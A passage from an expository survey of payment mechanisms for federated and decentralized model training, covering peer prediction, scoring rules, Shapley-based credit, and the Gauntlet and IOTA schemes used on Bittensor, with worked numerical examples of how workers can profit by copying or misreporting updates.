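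Full participation is then provably a Nash equilibrium with high probability, though other equilibria may exist. With ten workers and 95% confidence, the bound for the test requires about 2,700 examples from each worker, and as many reference examples, to estimate the biases to within 0.1, before adding a term for the complexity of the model class. The server must also see raw examples, which federated learning normally rules out. The proof also assumes that the test sample is typical of the worker's data, so a worker could pass by sending its cleanest records first.

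## Paying for agreement with other workers: peer prediction

Like Crémer and McLean's bets, peer prediction relies on the correlation between what different workers see. The server pays for each report according to how well it predicts another worker's report, so the server doesn't need to know the right answer. Economists designed such payments for tasks like reviewing restaurants and labelling images, where the payer has no right answer to check reports against, as is also the case with gradients computed on private data.

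### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability it stated and what then happened. The rule is proper if the forecaster expects the highest payment when it states the probability it believes, and strictly proper if it expects less from any other statement. Some obvious rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster states $q$ and receives $q$ if the event happens and $1-q$ if it doesn't. If it believes the event has a probability of 0.68, it expects 0.56 from stating 0.68 but 0.68 from stating 1, so it exaggerates.

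The quadratic rule pays $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't. A forecaster that believes the probability is $p$ then expects

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $q=p$. The rule stays proper if the server multiplies the payment by a positive constant or adds a fixed amount, but not if it squares the payment. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *FedServing*, pay firms whose models answer customers' queries. Their server scores a firm's stated probabilities quadratically against the labels that a randomly chosen peer reports, then adds one and squares the result. With two possible labels, and ignoring a separate penalty term, a firm that believes 68% would do best to state about 77%.

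### Forecasting another worker's report

A scoring rule needs an event that the server eventually observes, but the server never observes the true gradient in federated training. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed using another participant's report as the event.

Suppose each worker reports the sign of one coordinate of the gradient, which shows whether the loss rises or falls as one parameter increases. Plus and minus are equally common. A worker that computes its gradient finds the right sign 80% of the time, and workers' errors are independent. Two honest workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). The payment to worker 1 then works as follows.

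1. Worker 1 reports a sign, say plus.
2. The server calculates that an honest worker 2 will also report plus with probability 0.68.
3. The server scores this forecast against worker 2's actual report with the quadratic rule.

If worker 2 is honest, worker 1's expected payment is 0.78 for reporting the true sign and 0.65 for reporting the opposite sign. Worker 1 does not have to state a probability, because the server derives the forecast from the report.

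To do so, the server must know how often workers are right and how common each sign is. Honest reporting also isn't the best-paid equilibrium. If both workers always report plus, each receives 0.90 without computing anything, and neither gains by changing its report. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings showed that with two participants, one task and two possible answers, every incentive-compatible rule under which participants report only their answers has an equilibrium where uninformative reports pay more than honest ones.

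### Bonus tasks and penalty tasks

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh compared workers on several tasks, which removed the reward for giving the same report every time. With gradients, each coordinate is a task.

1. Two workers report signs for the same three or more coordinates.
2. The server secretly picks one coordinate as the bonus task and two others as penalty tasks, one for each worker.
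3. Worker 1 receives 1 if the two workers report the same sign on the bonus coordinate.
4. Worker 1 loses 1 if its sign on its own penalty coordinate equals worker 2's sign on the other penalty coordinate.

Agreement on two different coordinates can only be a coincidence, so the penalty measures how often the workers would agree by chance. The server has to keep its choice of coordinates secret, because workers who knew it could send the same sign on the bonus coordinate and opposite signs on the penalty coordinates, and earn 1 every time.

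| What the two workers do | Agree on the bonus task | Agree on the penalty tasks | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always report plus | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both report random signs | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One honest, one reverses every sign | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every sign | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both copy the sign of the last broadcast average | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

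Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is strongly truthful, which means that honesty pays more than any other strategy except one in which everybody relabels the answers in the same way. The last row doesn't contradict this theorem, because the theorem assumes that a worker learns about a coordinate only by doing the work. A federated worker can instead copy the signs of the last average update, which it knows from the broadcast models.

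A worker doesn't even need a partner. Let $q$ be the probability that the sign it sends is right, wherever that sign comes from. If its errors are independent of an honest peer's, the two agree with probability $0.8q+0.2(1-q)$, so the worker expects

$$0.6q - 0.3 .$$

An honest worker has $q=0.8$ and earns 0.18. Suppose the last update was a majority vote of nine honest workers, so its signs were right 98% of the time. If a tenth of the true signs have changed since then, a worker who copies that update is still right 88% of the time and earns 0.23. Copying pays more than working until about 19% of the signs have changed.

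By the same formula, an honest hospital with unusual data earns 0.03 if its true gradient has the common sign on only 55% of the coordinates. The server can make the payments sum to zero without changing incentives by charging each worker the average score of the pairs that exclude it, since a worker's report can't affect that charge. If the other workers are typical, the charge would be 0.18, so the hospital would pay a net 0.15.

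These theorems also assume that workers care only about their payments. Shnayder and colleagues exclude, for instance, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it customers. Rival firms in a federation have a similar motive to misreport, so the server must scale up the scores until a firm loses more by reporting a false sign than it gains from a worse model.

### More than two possible answers

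Suppose the server also wants to know whether each coordinate is large or small, so a report has four possible values, all equally common. Two honest workers report the same value on 40% of the coordinates, the same sign with a different size on 32%, and opposite signs on 28%. They would report the same value 25% of the time by chance, so they earn 0.15 under the rule that rewards identical reports. If both always report "large" with the right sign, they agree 72% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, so they earn 0.22 even though they give the server less information.

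Shnayder and colleagues proved that rewarding identical reports is strongly truthful if the answers are categorical, meaning that when one worker sees an answer, every other answer becomes less likely for the other worker. The answers in this example aren't categorical, because a worker that sees a large plus should think a small plus more likely too. Shnayder and colleagues found that the grades students gave one another on a large online course platform aren't categorical either.

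Their Correlated Agreement mechanism handles such cases. It uses a table, the Delta matrix, with an entry for each pair of possible answers:

$$\Delta(a,b) = P(a,b) - P(a)P(b).$$

The entry is positive if the pair occurs more often than chance would produce. The server keeps the bonus and penalty tasks but gives a score of 1 to every pair with a positive entry, not just to identical answers. If the workers turn their signals $a$ and $b$ into the reports $f_1(a)$ and $f_2(b)$, each expects

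$$\sum_{a,b} \Delta(a,b)\, S\big(f_1(a), f_2(b)\big),$$

where $S$ is 1 or 0. No strategy can do better than to collect all the positive entries and none of the negative ones, and honest workers do exactly that. A worker whose report ignores its signal earns zero, because every row and column of the matrix sums to zero. Shnayder and colleagues call this informed truthfulness.

In the four-value example, Correlated Agreement pays honest workers 0.22, the same as workers that leave out the sizes. This removes the gain from leaving them out but doesn't make reporting them pay more. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) rules out such ties by requiring that no two rows and no two columns of the table of scores be identical. The example fails this condition because the rows for a large plus and a small plus are identical.

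The server has to know which pairs are positively correlated, but not how strongly. Shnayder and colleagues also describe a version in which the server learns this from reports on many tasks, and honesty is then optimal up to a small error.

In 2016, Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck put these rules into a common framework that pays a worker the mutual information between its reports and another worker's. Mutual information here measures how far the joint distribution of the reports is from what independent reports would produce. A worker can't raise it by discarding or scrambling its own signal. Correlated Agreement is the special case where the distance is the sum of the positive entries of the Delta matrix. With Shannon mutual information, honest workers in the sign example share 0.096 bits per coordinate, and workers that copy the last average share 1 bit. Copying then pays about ten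 times as much as honesty, compared with 2.8 times under the agreement rule.

### A table for whole gradients

A server that treated a whole gradient as one answer would need a table entry for every pair of possible gradients. Even if it kept only each coordinate's sign, $d$ coordinates would allow $2^d$ reports and $4^d$ pairs. Ten coordinates would need about a million entries, and twenty would need about a trillion. For McMahan and colleagues' network of 1.7 million parameters, the number of entries would have about a million digits. The server would almost never see the same pair twice, so it couldn't learn which reports are correlated. Designers have four ways to avoid this problem.

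**Coordinates as tasks.** *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) treats each parameter as a task and sorts its reported changes into $h$ levels, so the table has only $h^2$ entries. The method learns a separate table for each pair of workers, because workers' data differ. It also splits the parameters into two halves and scores each half with the table learned from the other. Otherwise a pair of values that occurred only once would look correlated and earn a reward. The guarantee needs on the order of $9h^2\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ samples, where $\epsilon$ is the largest gain from lying and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the omitted constant is 1, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 173,000 parameters for 8 levels and 177 million for 256 levels.

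The method assumes that parameters are independent and follow the same distribution. Lv and colleagues ran two statistical tests on one random pair of parameters and found no significant difference or correlation, which is weak evidence about the rest. More importantly, a worker that knows the last average can tell the coordinates apart, which is why copying pays. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) adapts Correlated Agreement to tasks that aren't alike, but the server must know the joint distribution of answers for the bonus task and how common each answer is on every other task. For gradients, those numbers would change in every round.

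Coordinate scores also don't penalize amplification if the reports are signs. A worker that triples its gradient keeps every sign and receives the same payment, so the server should limit the size of the update it applies. Reporting several levels instead of signs helps somewhat, because amplified values move to higher levels.

**Random projections.** The server can draw a random direction $v$ after the workers have committed to their reports and use the sign of $\langle v, m_i\rangle$ as worker $i$'s answer. If the components of $v$ are independent normal draws, two reports at an angle of $\theta$ degrees give the same sign with probability $1-\theta/180$, whatever the dimension. The agreement above chance is therefore $1/2-\theta/180$, which is 0.18 at 57.6 degrees and 0.03 at 85 degrees. The server therefore needs many projections when the gradients are noisy.

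The server has to calculate the penalty from reports in different rounds. If it projected reports from the same round onto two different directions, workers that always send the same fixed vector would agree on every bonus task but only half of the penalty tasks, and would earn 0.5. If it projects reports from different rounds onto the same direction, these workers also agree on every penalty task and earn nothing. This method assumes that the rounds are alike, and it doesn't prevent workers from amplifying their gradients, because amplification leaves the angle unchanged.

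**Predictions on a shared dataset.** *Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020) has the server run each reported model on its own examples, treating each example as a task and the predicted class as the answer. For handwritten digits, the table of answer pairs has 100 entries however large the network is. The server needs suitable data but not necessarily labels. For the two-class case without labels, Liu and Wei assume that both models are better than guessing and that their errors are independent given the true label. Independence is less plausible in federated training because all workers start each round from the same model and inherit its mistakes.

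**Learned estimates of mutual information.** The server can also replace the table with a neural network that gives any pair of reports a score between 0 and 1. It trains the network to give high scores to pairs from the same round and low scores to pairs from different rounds. The difference between the two average scores can't exceed the sum of the positive entries of the full Delta matrix, and a perfect network would reach that sum. A real network falls short, so a worker may gain by simplifying its report in a way that makes the correlation easier to detect. The method also needs many rounds in which the correlation stays roughly the same, and the server must score reports that it didn't use to train the network.

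### A learned table can reward reversed signs

Learning the table from reports can also reward a worker for reversing its answers. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six tasks, in which one worker reports 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other reverses every answer. The server learns from these reports that opposite answers go together, so it rewards disagreement, and the second worker earns 0.5, the same as if it had been honest. In a federated test of Lv and colleagues' method, a worker that reversed its signs earned as much as the others, although the model's accuracy fell.

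Witt and colleagues therefore fix the table in advance and reward only identical reports, as Dasgupta and Ghosh did. The server can then pay workers without first collecting everyone's reports. Under this rule, an honest worker that has an error rate $\alpha$, when a share $\lambda$ of its peers reverse their signs, expects

$$(1-2\lambda)\left[\tfrac12 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\right].$$

For $\alpha=0.2$ this is 0.18 if no peers cheat and 0.09 if a quarter do. As long as fewer than half of the peers cheat, it stays positive and honest workers earn more than those that reverse their signs.

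The rule requires categorical answers, which for signs means that each worker must be right more than half the time about a direction that all workers share. Witt and colleagues argue that this is easy to satisfy, since workers start from the same model and reduce the same loss. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's may not meet this requirement, because the direction that suits most workers may be wrong for its data.

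### What the federated proposals tested

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, translate the terms of peer prediction into federated learning. A task is an image to classify or a parameter to set, the signal is what the worker learns about it by training, and the report is what the worker sends. They sketch a system that pays workers automatically through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, but haven't built it. They list several obstacles: Correlated Agreement needs information about the distribution of everyone's reports, its Delta matrix takes too much computation for a blockchain, and their design doesn't settle who combines the updates.

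*Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design in which workers send labels instead of gradients. Each worker trains its own model and uses it to label a public set of unlabelled images. All workers then train on the majority label for each image.

| Proposal | Task | Report | False reports in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
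| Liu and Wei, 2020 | An image in the server's dataset | The class that the worker's model predicts | Randomly altered predictions |
| Lv and colleagues, 2021 | A parameter | The change in the parameter, in 8 or 256 levels | Random noise, or an honest update plus noise |
| Witt and colleagues, 2021 | A public image | A class label | Random labels, or ten classes merged into two |
| Witt and colleagues, 2026 | A parameter or a public image | A sign or a class label | Zero or random updates, and reversed signs |

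Liu and Wei tested two models, a strong and a weak one, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They trained each model on 25,000 random images and then altered up to half of its predictions at random. In most runs the score fell steadily as the share of altered predictions rose, with or without true labels. Without labels, the scores became erratic when the changes exceeded 35% and affected only a few pairs of easily confused classes. Under an attack simulating 30% adversarial workers, the results held on the digits but fluctuated more on the photographs, where the models were only 62% and 77% accurate. The two models never exchanged updates, so the experiment tested the scoring rule but not federated training.

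Liu and Wei also calculate what share of adversaries the rule tolerates with two classes. If the honest workers' models are as accurate as the best possible model, the limit is half. If the honest workers' models misclassify 20% of each class and the best possible model misclassifies 5%, the limit falls to 40%.

Lv and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 100 workers that each held images of only a few digits, drawing 20 workers per round. They used the scores to weight the updates in the average, so the experiments show whether the scores detect bad updates but not how workers respond to payments. When up to 20% of workers sent random noise, those workers received almost no weight, compared with 5% each in Federated Averaging. When 50% sent noise, they received more weight, but still less than in Federated Averaging. When all workers were honest, accuracy on the digits was slightly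 lower than with Federated Averaging (94.2% instead of 94.6%), while results on data from the shopping site Taobao were better.

In the labelling scheme of 2021, worker $i$ receives for each image

$$\lambda\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\frac{\mathbb{1}[x_i=x_p]}{R(x_i)}-\beta\Big),$$

where the sum runs over $n$ peers, $x_i$ and $x_p$ are labels, $R(x)$ is the share of label $x$ among the others' reports, $\lambda$ scales the payment and $\beta$ is a fixed penalty. A match on a rare label pays more than a match on a common one. A worker that guesses label $x$ without looking matches a peer with probability $R(x)$ and receives $1/R(x)$ when it does, so it expects $1-\beta$ per image before scaling, whatever it guesses. With $\beta$ at 1 or above, guessing can't make a profit. Merging classes doesn't help either. If ten classes are equally common, a match pays 10, but if all workers merge them into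 two it pays only 2.

The bonus for rare labels can also tempt an honest worker to lie. Witt and colleagues give the example of a worker who thinks label A has a probability of 80% and label B 20%, when A makes up 90% of all labels and B 10%. Ignoring the penalty, the worker earns 0.89 on average by reporting A and 2 by reporting B. Witt and colleagues note that this can't happen if the classes are equally common, but classes in medical data rarely are.

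To stop workers from copying each other's labels within a round, each worker first sends a hash of its labels, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. Workers reveal their labels only after everyone has committed, and a worker that refuses to reveal them loses its deposit. A worker can still use what it knows from earlier rounds. In a single-round test with ten workers and 40,000 public images, honest workers earned more than both random labellers and colluders that merged classes.

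The 2026 tests of the agreement rule are closer to current practice. Five workers trained a circuit-board inspection model on 672 images, and the rule paid less to a worker with poor data. Witt and colleagues also used it while workers adjusted small add-on modules of large language models for general text, finance, medicine and code. The signs of the updates were categorical in all four areas over ten rounds. Free-riders earned about zero, and workers that reversed their signs lost money. Witt and colleagues define a worker that makes no effort as one that submits random predictions or zero or random updates, and the theory also predicts a payment of zero for these. The definition leaves out copying the last update, which takes as little effort and which the theory predicts will be profitable.

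### The cheap-signal objection

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, present copying as one case of a general problem. In their example, students grade one another's essays, and each student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and grammar. If all students grade by length, their grades agree well, and the server cannot tell this agreement from the kind that careful reading produces.

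Their proof applies to every rule that bases payments only on reports and needs no advance knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Take any two signal distributions, $F$ and $F'$, that workers would report honestly in equilibrium under the rule, where $F$ pays every worker at least as much as $F'$. Suppose that honest gradients follow $F'$ and some free signal follows $F$. If all workers report the free signal, they are all better off than under honesty, because they earn at least as much and save the cost of computing. The theorem shows that such a situation exists for every rule, but not that it arises in every federation.

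Federated workers can easily construct a shared signal that takes no effort. They could agree to report plus whenever a hash of the round number and the coordinate's index is even, and minus otherwise. These signs look random and contain no information about anyone's data, but they earn 0.5 per coordinate under the agreement rule, compared with 0.18 for honest work. Gao and colleagues use the same hashing technique to show that workers can almost always obtain an evenly distributed signal of this kind.

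Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen showed in 2014 that rules which pay people for matching each other elicit common knowledge, meaning what everybody knows that everybody knows, rather than private information. Without verification or restrictions on what participants may know, no rule is guaranteed to elicit anything more. The squared-distance charge likewise draws reports towards what workers expect one another to report. In training, the common knowledge includes the current model and the last update, but the server is paying for what is new in each worker's data.

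One reply is that workers would have to coordinate, and that honest workers are usually the majority. Witt and colleagues prove that a minority can't gain by relabelling its answers. Their proof doesn't cover copying the last update, which can pay a lone worker more than honesty even when everybody else is honest. Gao and colleagues report that in experiments with people, some groups answered truthfully and another colluded. Coordination may be easier among federated workers, because they run software and a single modified program could spread the strategy to all of them.

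The server can also pay only for agreement that the public information doesn't explain. It can group the coordinates by the sign of the last average and draw the bonus and penalty tasks from the same group. Workers that copy the average then agree on every penalty task too and earn zero. If the last average is right with probability $q$, honest workers earn $0.72\,q(1-q)$. This is 0.18 when the average is uninformative but only 0.065 when it is right 90% of the time, so the server has to increase the bonus and penalty as training becomes more predictable. The correction works only for signals that take no work to obtain and that the server knows about, so workers that use a secret hash rule still earn 0.5.

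Gao and colleagues conclude that the server needs some trusted information. They propose checking a few reports against reliable evaluations and paying a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that this needs no more checks than adding checks to any of the peer-prediction rules they examined.

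## Paying for measured improvement of the model

Gao and colleagues address the problem of low-effort signals with trusted information, which many servers already hold as test data. Such a server can measure the model's loss, apply one worker's report, measure the loss again and pay the worker for the reduction. The server doesn't need to know how workers' reports are correlated, and the other workers' reports don't affect the payment. But a worker earns money for any report that improves the model, whether or not the report is its true gradient.

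### The fall in loss

Let $L(\theta, D)$ be the loss of a model $\theta$ on the server's test data $D$. In round $t$, worker $i$'s report has the score

$$s_i = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta m_i, D),$$

where $\beta$ is the length of the test step. The score is positive if the report improves the model.

In the example with four workers and one parameter, suppose the test data mix the four workers' data equally, so that $L$ is the workers' average loss. This average is lowest at $x = 1.25$ and exceeds its minimum by $1.5(x-1.25)^2$ elsewhere. If training has reached $x = 2$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, a report $m$ scores $0.225m - 0.015m^2$.

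Worker 3's optimum is 2, so its true gradient is 0 and it scores 0. If it sends 7.5 instead, the test step lands on 1.25 and the score is 0.84. Workers 1, 2 and 4 have true gradients of 4, 2 and 3, which score 0.66, 0.39 and 0.54, so the false report earns the most.

Any other worker would also do best by sending 7.5, because the formula does not depend on the sender's data. The server's test data alone determine the best report.

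Worker 3 doesn't have to know this number to profit. If honest training with a step of 0.1 brought the model to 2, the previous round's average report was 3.21, which every worker can calculate from the last two models. Sending 3.21 again scores 0.57, more than workers 2 and 4 earn by computing their gradients. Test data alone therefore don't prevent copying.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

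If the server scores each report separately, it can pay several workers for the same improvement. The four honest scores add up to 1.59, but the server applies the average report of 2.25, which lowers the loss by only 0.43.

The leave-one-out value corrects for this by comparing the model built from all the reports with the model built from all except worker $i$'s. A VCG payment also compares outcomes with and without a worker, but it uses the losses the other workers report, whereas here the server measures the loss on its own data.

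The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, also takes every smaller group into account.

1. Put the workers in some order.
2. Add their reports one at a time, and measure the loss of the model made from the average so far.
3. Credit each worker with the change in loss when its report enters.
4. Repeat for every possible order and average the credits.

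The table gives all three values at $x = 2$.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | |
| Separate score | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shapley value | 0.27 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual improvement, so a server could use them to divide a fixed budget. The leave-one-out values are close to zero because the other workers can nearly replace any one worker. Worker 2's is negative because its report, though it points the right way, is shorter than the others' average and so shortens the step.

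Neither method gives worker 3 an incentive to report honestly. If it sends 7.5, its leave-one-out value rises from −0.11 to 0.13 and its Shapley value from −0.12 to 0.35. Worker 2 can also gain by copying worker 1's report, which raises its own leave-one-out value from −0.01 to 0.06 and lowers worker 1's from 0.10 to 0.06. Both methods divide credit using only the reports the server received, regardless of how the workers produced them.

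The methods differ greatly in how many loss measurements they need. Separate scores and leave-one-out values each need one per worker plus one more, so 21 for 20 workers. The exact Shapley value needs one for every group of workers, which is over a million for 20 workers. A server can estimate it from randomly chosen orders, and 100 orders of 20 workers take at most 2,000 measurements. These counts are for a single round. To measure a worker's contribution to a whole training run, the server would have to train again without that worker, and the exact Shapley value would need a training run for every group.

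### When a useful lie is welcome

Worker 3's lie improves the model more than an honest report would. If everyone is honest, the round moves the model from 2 to 1.775 and the average loss falls from 3.31 to 2.88. If worker 3 sends 7.5 instead, the model moves to 1.59 and the average loss falls to 2.64. But the model then ends up further from worker 3's own optimum, so worker 3's loss is 0.36 higher than if it had been honest. It will send 7.5 only if the payment makes up for that.

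A server that needs workers only for their labour has no reason to object. It could have worked out 7.5 from its own test data, but testing a report takes much less computation than producing one. Testing needs only the model's predictions on a small sample, while training also needs gradients, over far more data. Companies that train language models on public text are in this position because anyone can download the text, but computing power is scarce. In this setting, a worker may even improve on its instructions, for instance by processing more data than the server asked for. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, give this as a reason to pay for results instead of checking that each worker performed a prescribed computation.

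The lie is a problem if the server needs information that only the worker's data contain. Suppose the server's test data come only from workers 1, 2 and 4. Their average loss is lowest at $x = 0.5$, so the scores reward reports that push the model there, where worker 3's loss is 8.75. At $x = 1.25$, where training converges if every worker is honest, worker 3's true gradient is −4.5 and gets a score of −0.88. If worker 3 is the only hospital that treats a rare disease, the server charges it for reporting information that the other hospitals lack.

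Representative test data don't fully solve this problem. At 1.25 the four honest gradients are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. They average to zero, but each one alone would raise the loss, so the scores are −0.09, −0.004, −0.30 and −0.03, and every worker would score higher by sending zero. Leave-one-out values avoid this fault. If any one worker were left out, the others' average would move the model away from 1.25, so the values are positive: 0.010, 0.0004, 0.034 and 0.004. Worker 3 earns the most, and no worker could raise its value by lying, because the honest reports together already keep the model at 1.25, where the loss is lowest.

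The length of the test step also matters. If the server tests reports with a step of 0.05 but trains with 0.1, the best report at $x = 2$ doubles to 15. If all four workers send 15, the model moves from 2 to 0.5, where the average loss is the same as at 2. A server that pays for measured improvement therefore has to limit the length of the reports it applies, or test them with the step it will use in training.

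### Gauntlet's loss score and rating

The largest trial of loss-based payment took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. The network consists of subnets, each with its own task and payment rule. On subnet 3, a company first called Templar and later Covenant AI trained language models using a payment rule called Gauntlet, which Lidin and colleagues describe. Anyone could join without approval, using any hardware. Validators, participants who put their own tokens at risk, acted as the server and scored the workers' reports.

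In each round a validator picks a few workers at random and calculates their loss scores on a random sample of the training data. Lidin and colleagues set the test step $\beta$ below the learning rate, because a single worker's report is noisier than the average and a long step often makes a good report look harmful. The validator keeps only the sign of each component before it tests a report, so a worker can't raise its score by scaling up its gradient.

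Loss scores vary a lot from round to round even if a worker behaves the same way, so a worker tested in an easy round would look better than one tested in a hard round. Within a round, though, Lidin and colleagues found that workers that had processed more data scored higher. The validator therefore treats each round as a game between the workers it picked and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games.

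Lidin and colleagues tested the rating in a simulation with three workers. One processed 800,000 tokens (pieces of text) per round, one processed the standard 400,000, and one had paused for three rounds and continued from an outdated model. The rating soon ranked them correctly, although their loss scores fluctuated from step to step. The test shows the rating can detect differences in effort and synchronisation, but none of the workers tried to exploit it.

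### The assigned-data test

Workers on Bittensor upload their reports to storage that everyone can read, so a late worker could download another's report and submit it as its own. Lidin and colleagues discourage this by assigning each worker its own portion of the training data in every round. A report computed on some examples usually lowers the loss on those examples more than on others. The validator therefore compares the report's score on the assigned data, $s^{\text{own}}$, with its score on random data, $s^{\text{rand}}$, and updates a running average:

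$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}(s^{\text{own}} - s^{\text{rand}}).$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how slowly the average changes. If a worker's assigned score is the higher one in a share $q$ of the checks, $\mu$ settles around $2q - 1$. So $\mu$ is around 0.6 for a worker that passes 80% of the checks and around zero for a copier, whose report has no special connection with its assigned data.

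A copier's $\mu$ still fluctuates. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, its standard deviation would be about 0.23, so a lucky copier would look like an honest worker with a weak signal for a while. The test also ignores the size of the difference between the two scores, so a worker might copy most of its report, add a small gradient computed on its assigned data and still pass more than half the checks. Lidin and colleagues don't test this strategy.

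Gauntlet makes copying unprofitable by comparing a report's effect on the worker's assigned examples with its effect on random ones. The server therefore has to know what data each worker should have used, so the test can't be used with the private data that federated learning was designed for, such as hospital records.

Validators also run quick checks on a larger group of workers. A worker fails if it misses the deadline, sends nothing, uses the wrong format or trains an outdated model. To detect outdated models, the validator has each worker send two parameters from every block of its model, estimates how many steps they are from its own copy, and fails the worker if the estimate is more than three. Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to 24% of its former value.

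### From scores to payments

A worker's final score $P$ is $\mu$ times its loss rating, so it needs both a useful report and evidence of having worked on the assigned data. The validator then gives worker $i$ the share

$$\frac{(P_i - P_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (P_k - P_{\min})^2}$$

of the payments, where $P_{\min}$ is the lowest score.

Suppose five workers score 10, 8, 6, 0 and −2, and the worker who scored 0 is a copier. Subtracting the lowest score gives 12, 10, 8, 2 and 0, and squaring these gives shares of 46%, 32%, 21%, 1% and 0. Without squaring, the copier would get 6%. It gets something in either case because another worker scored lower.

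Lidin and colleagues chose to square scores mainly to encourage participants to pool their hardware. If someone with ten GPUs (the chips used for training) could score 10 with one worker or 1 with each of ten, registering one worker would give them ten times the weight. This incentive depends on scores rising steeply with computing power, because ten small workers would earn more in total than one large worker if each scored above about 32% of the large one's score.

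The shares always sum to one, regardless of the reports' quality. If every worker did half as much training, the ratings and payments would barely change, although the model would improve more slowly. Each worker still has a reason to outdo the others, so the rule works like a tournament. A worker's share also rises when its rivals' scores fall, which gives it a reason to sabotage its rivals if it can do so easily.

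The scores also determine whose reports are used to update the model. In the first run, the 15 workers with the highest shares each received a weight of one fifteenth, and the rest received none. Workers outside the top 15 could still earn money and were ready to replace any that dropped out. The workers scaled all reports to the same length before averaging them, then applied only the sign of each component of the result. Lidin and colleagues chose these simple safeguards because more elaborate robust aggregation takes a lot of computation or slows training. They acknowledge that a malicious worker may escape detection, or send one harmful report before its weight falls.

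### Templar-1B and Covenant-72B

The first run trained Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, over 20,000 rounds in 2025. Each round combined 15 reports, and validators checked five workers, so each worker in the top 15 faced a full check at most about once every three rounds on average.

Lidin and colleagues compared Templar-1B with a model they trained centrally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue. On two other tests, Templar-1B scored 71.4% against the central model's 71.9%, and 59.2% against 58.9%. Its loss also fell faster in the first half of training, which Lidin and colleagues attribute to workers processing more data or tuning their settings. They couldn't measure how much data the workers used but estimate it at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the central model.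 The payments may have led workers to do more work, but Templar-1B may also have needed up to two thirds more data to reach the same quality.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reported training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each worker needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. In each round, it trained on its own for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then sent a report compressed by a factor of more than 146. Validators again used Gauntlet to choose whose reports to combine, up to 20 per round. On average, 24.4 workers sent reports each round, and 16.9 of those reports were used. At least 70 different workers contributed over the whole run.

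| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Over the internet, open to anyone | Data centre | Data centre |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |

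Covenant-72B did slightly better than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU with about half as many tokens, but worse on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparisons aren't fully controlled, since the models differ in their data and training methods. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that the run used about 160 chips, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of thousands. He calls the run a long way from the frontier.

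### Paying for work in IOTA

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that workers on Bittensor's subnet 9 used to train complete models in a contest where the winner took the whole reward, which led them to hoard models instead of sharing progress. In IOTA, the workers train one model together, each handling only a few of its layers. Workers send their outputs to workers on the next layers, and gradients travel back the same way.

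This makes it harder to score a report by its effect on the loss, because each worker's contribution depends on what the others on the path did. The first version of IOTA instead pays a fixed amount for each backward pass (the computation that produces gradients), and validators check workers by rerunning part of a randomly chosen worker's computation. Workers gain nothing by guessing which reports would score well on the loss. But they also have no reason to look for better training methods, because validators can only approve work that they can reproduce. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

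They also propose a rule called CLASP, inspired by the Shapley value, that measures each worker's effect on the loss. The system sends each training example along a random path with one worker per layer and records the path and the resulting loss. It then averages the loss over the examples each worker handled, and a worker with an unusually high average is suspect. Training already produces these losses, so CLASP avoids the extra loss measurements that account for most of the computation in exact Shapley values.

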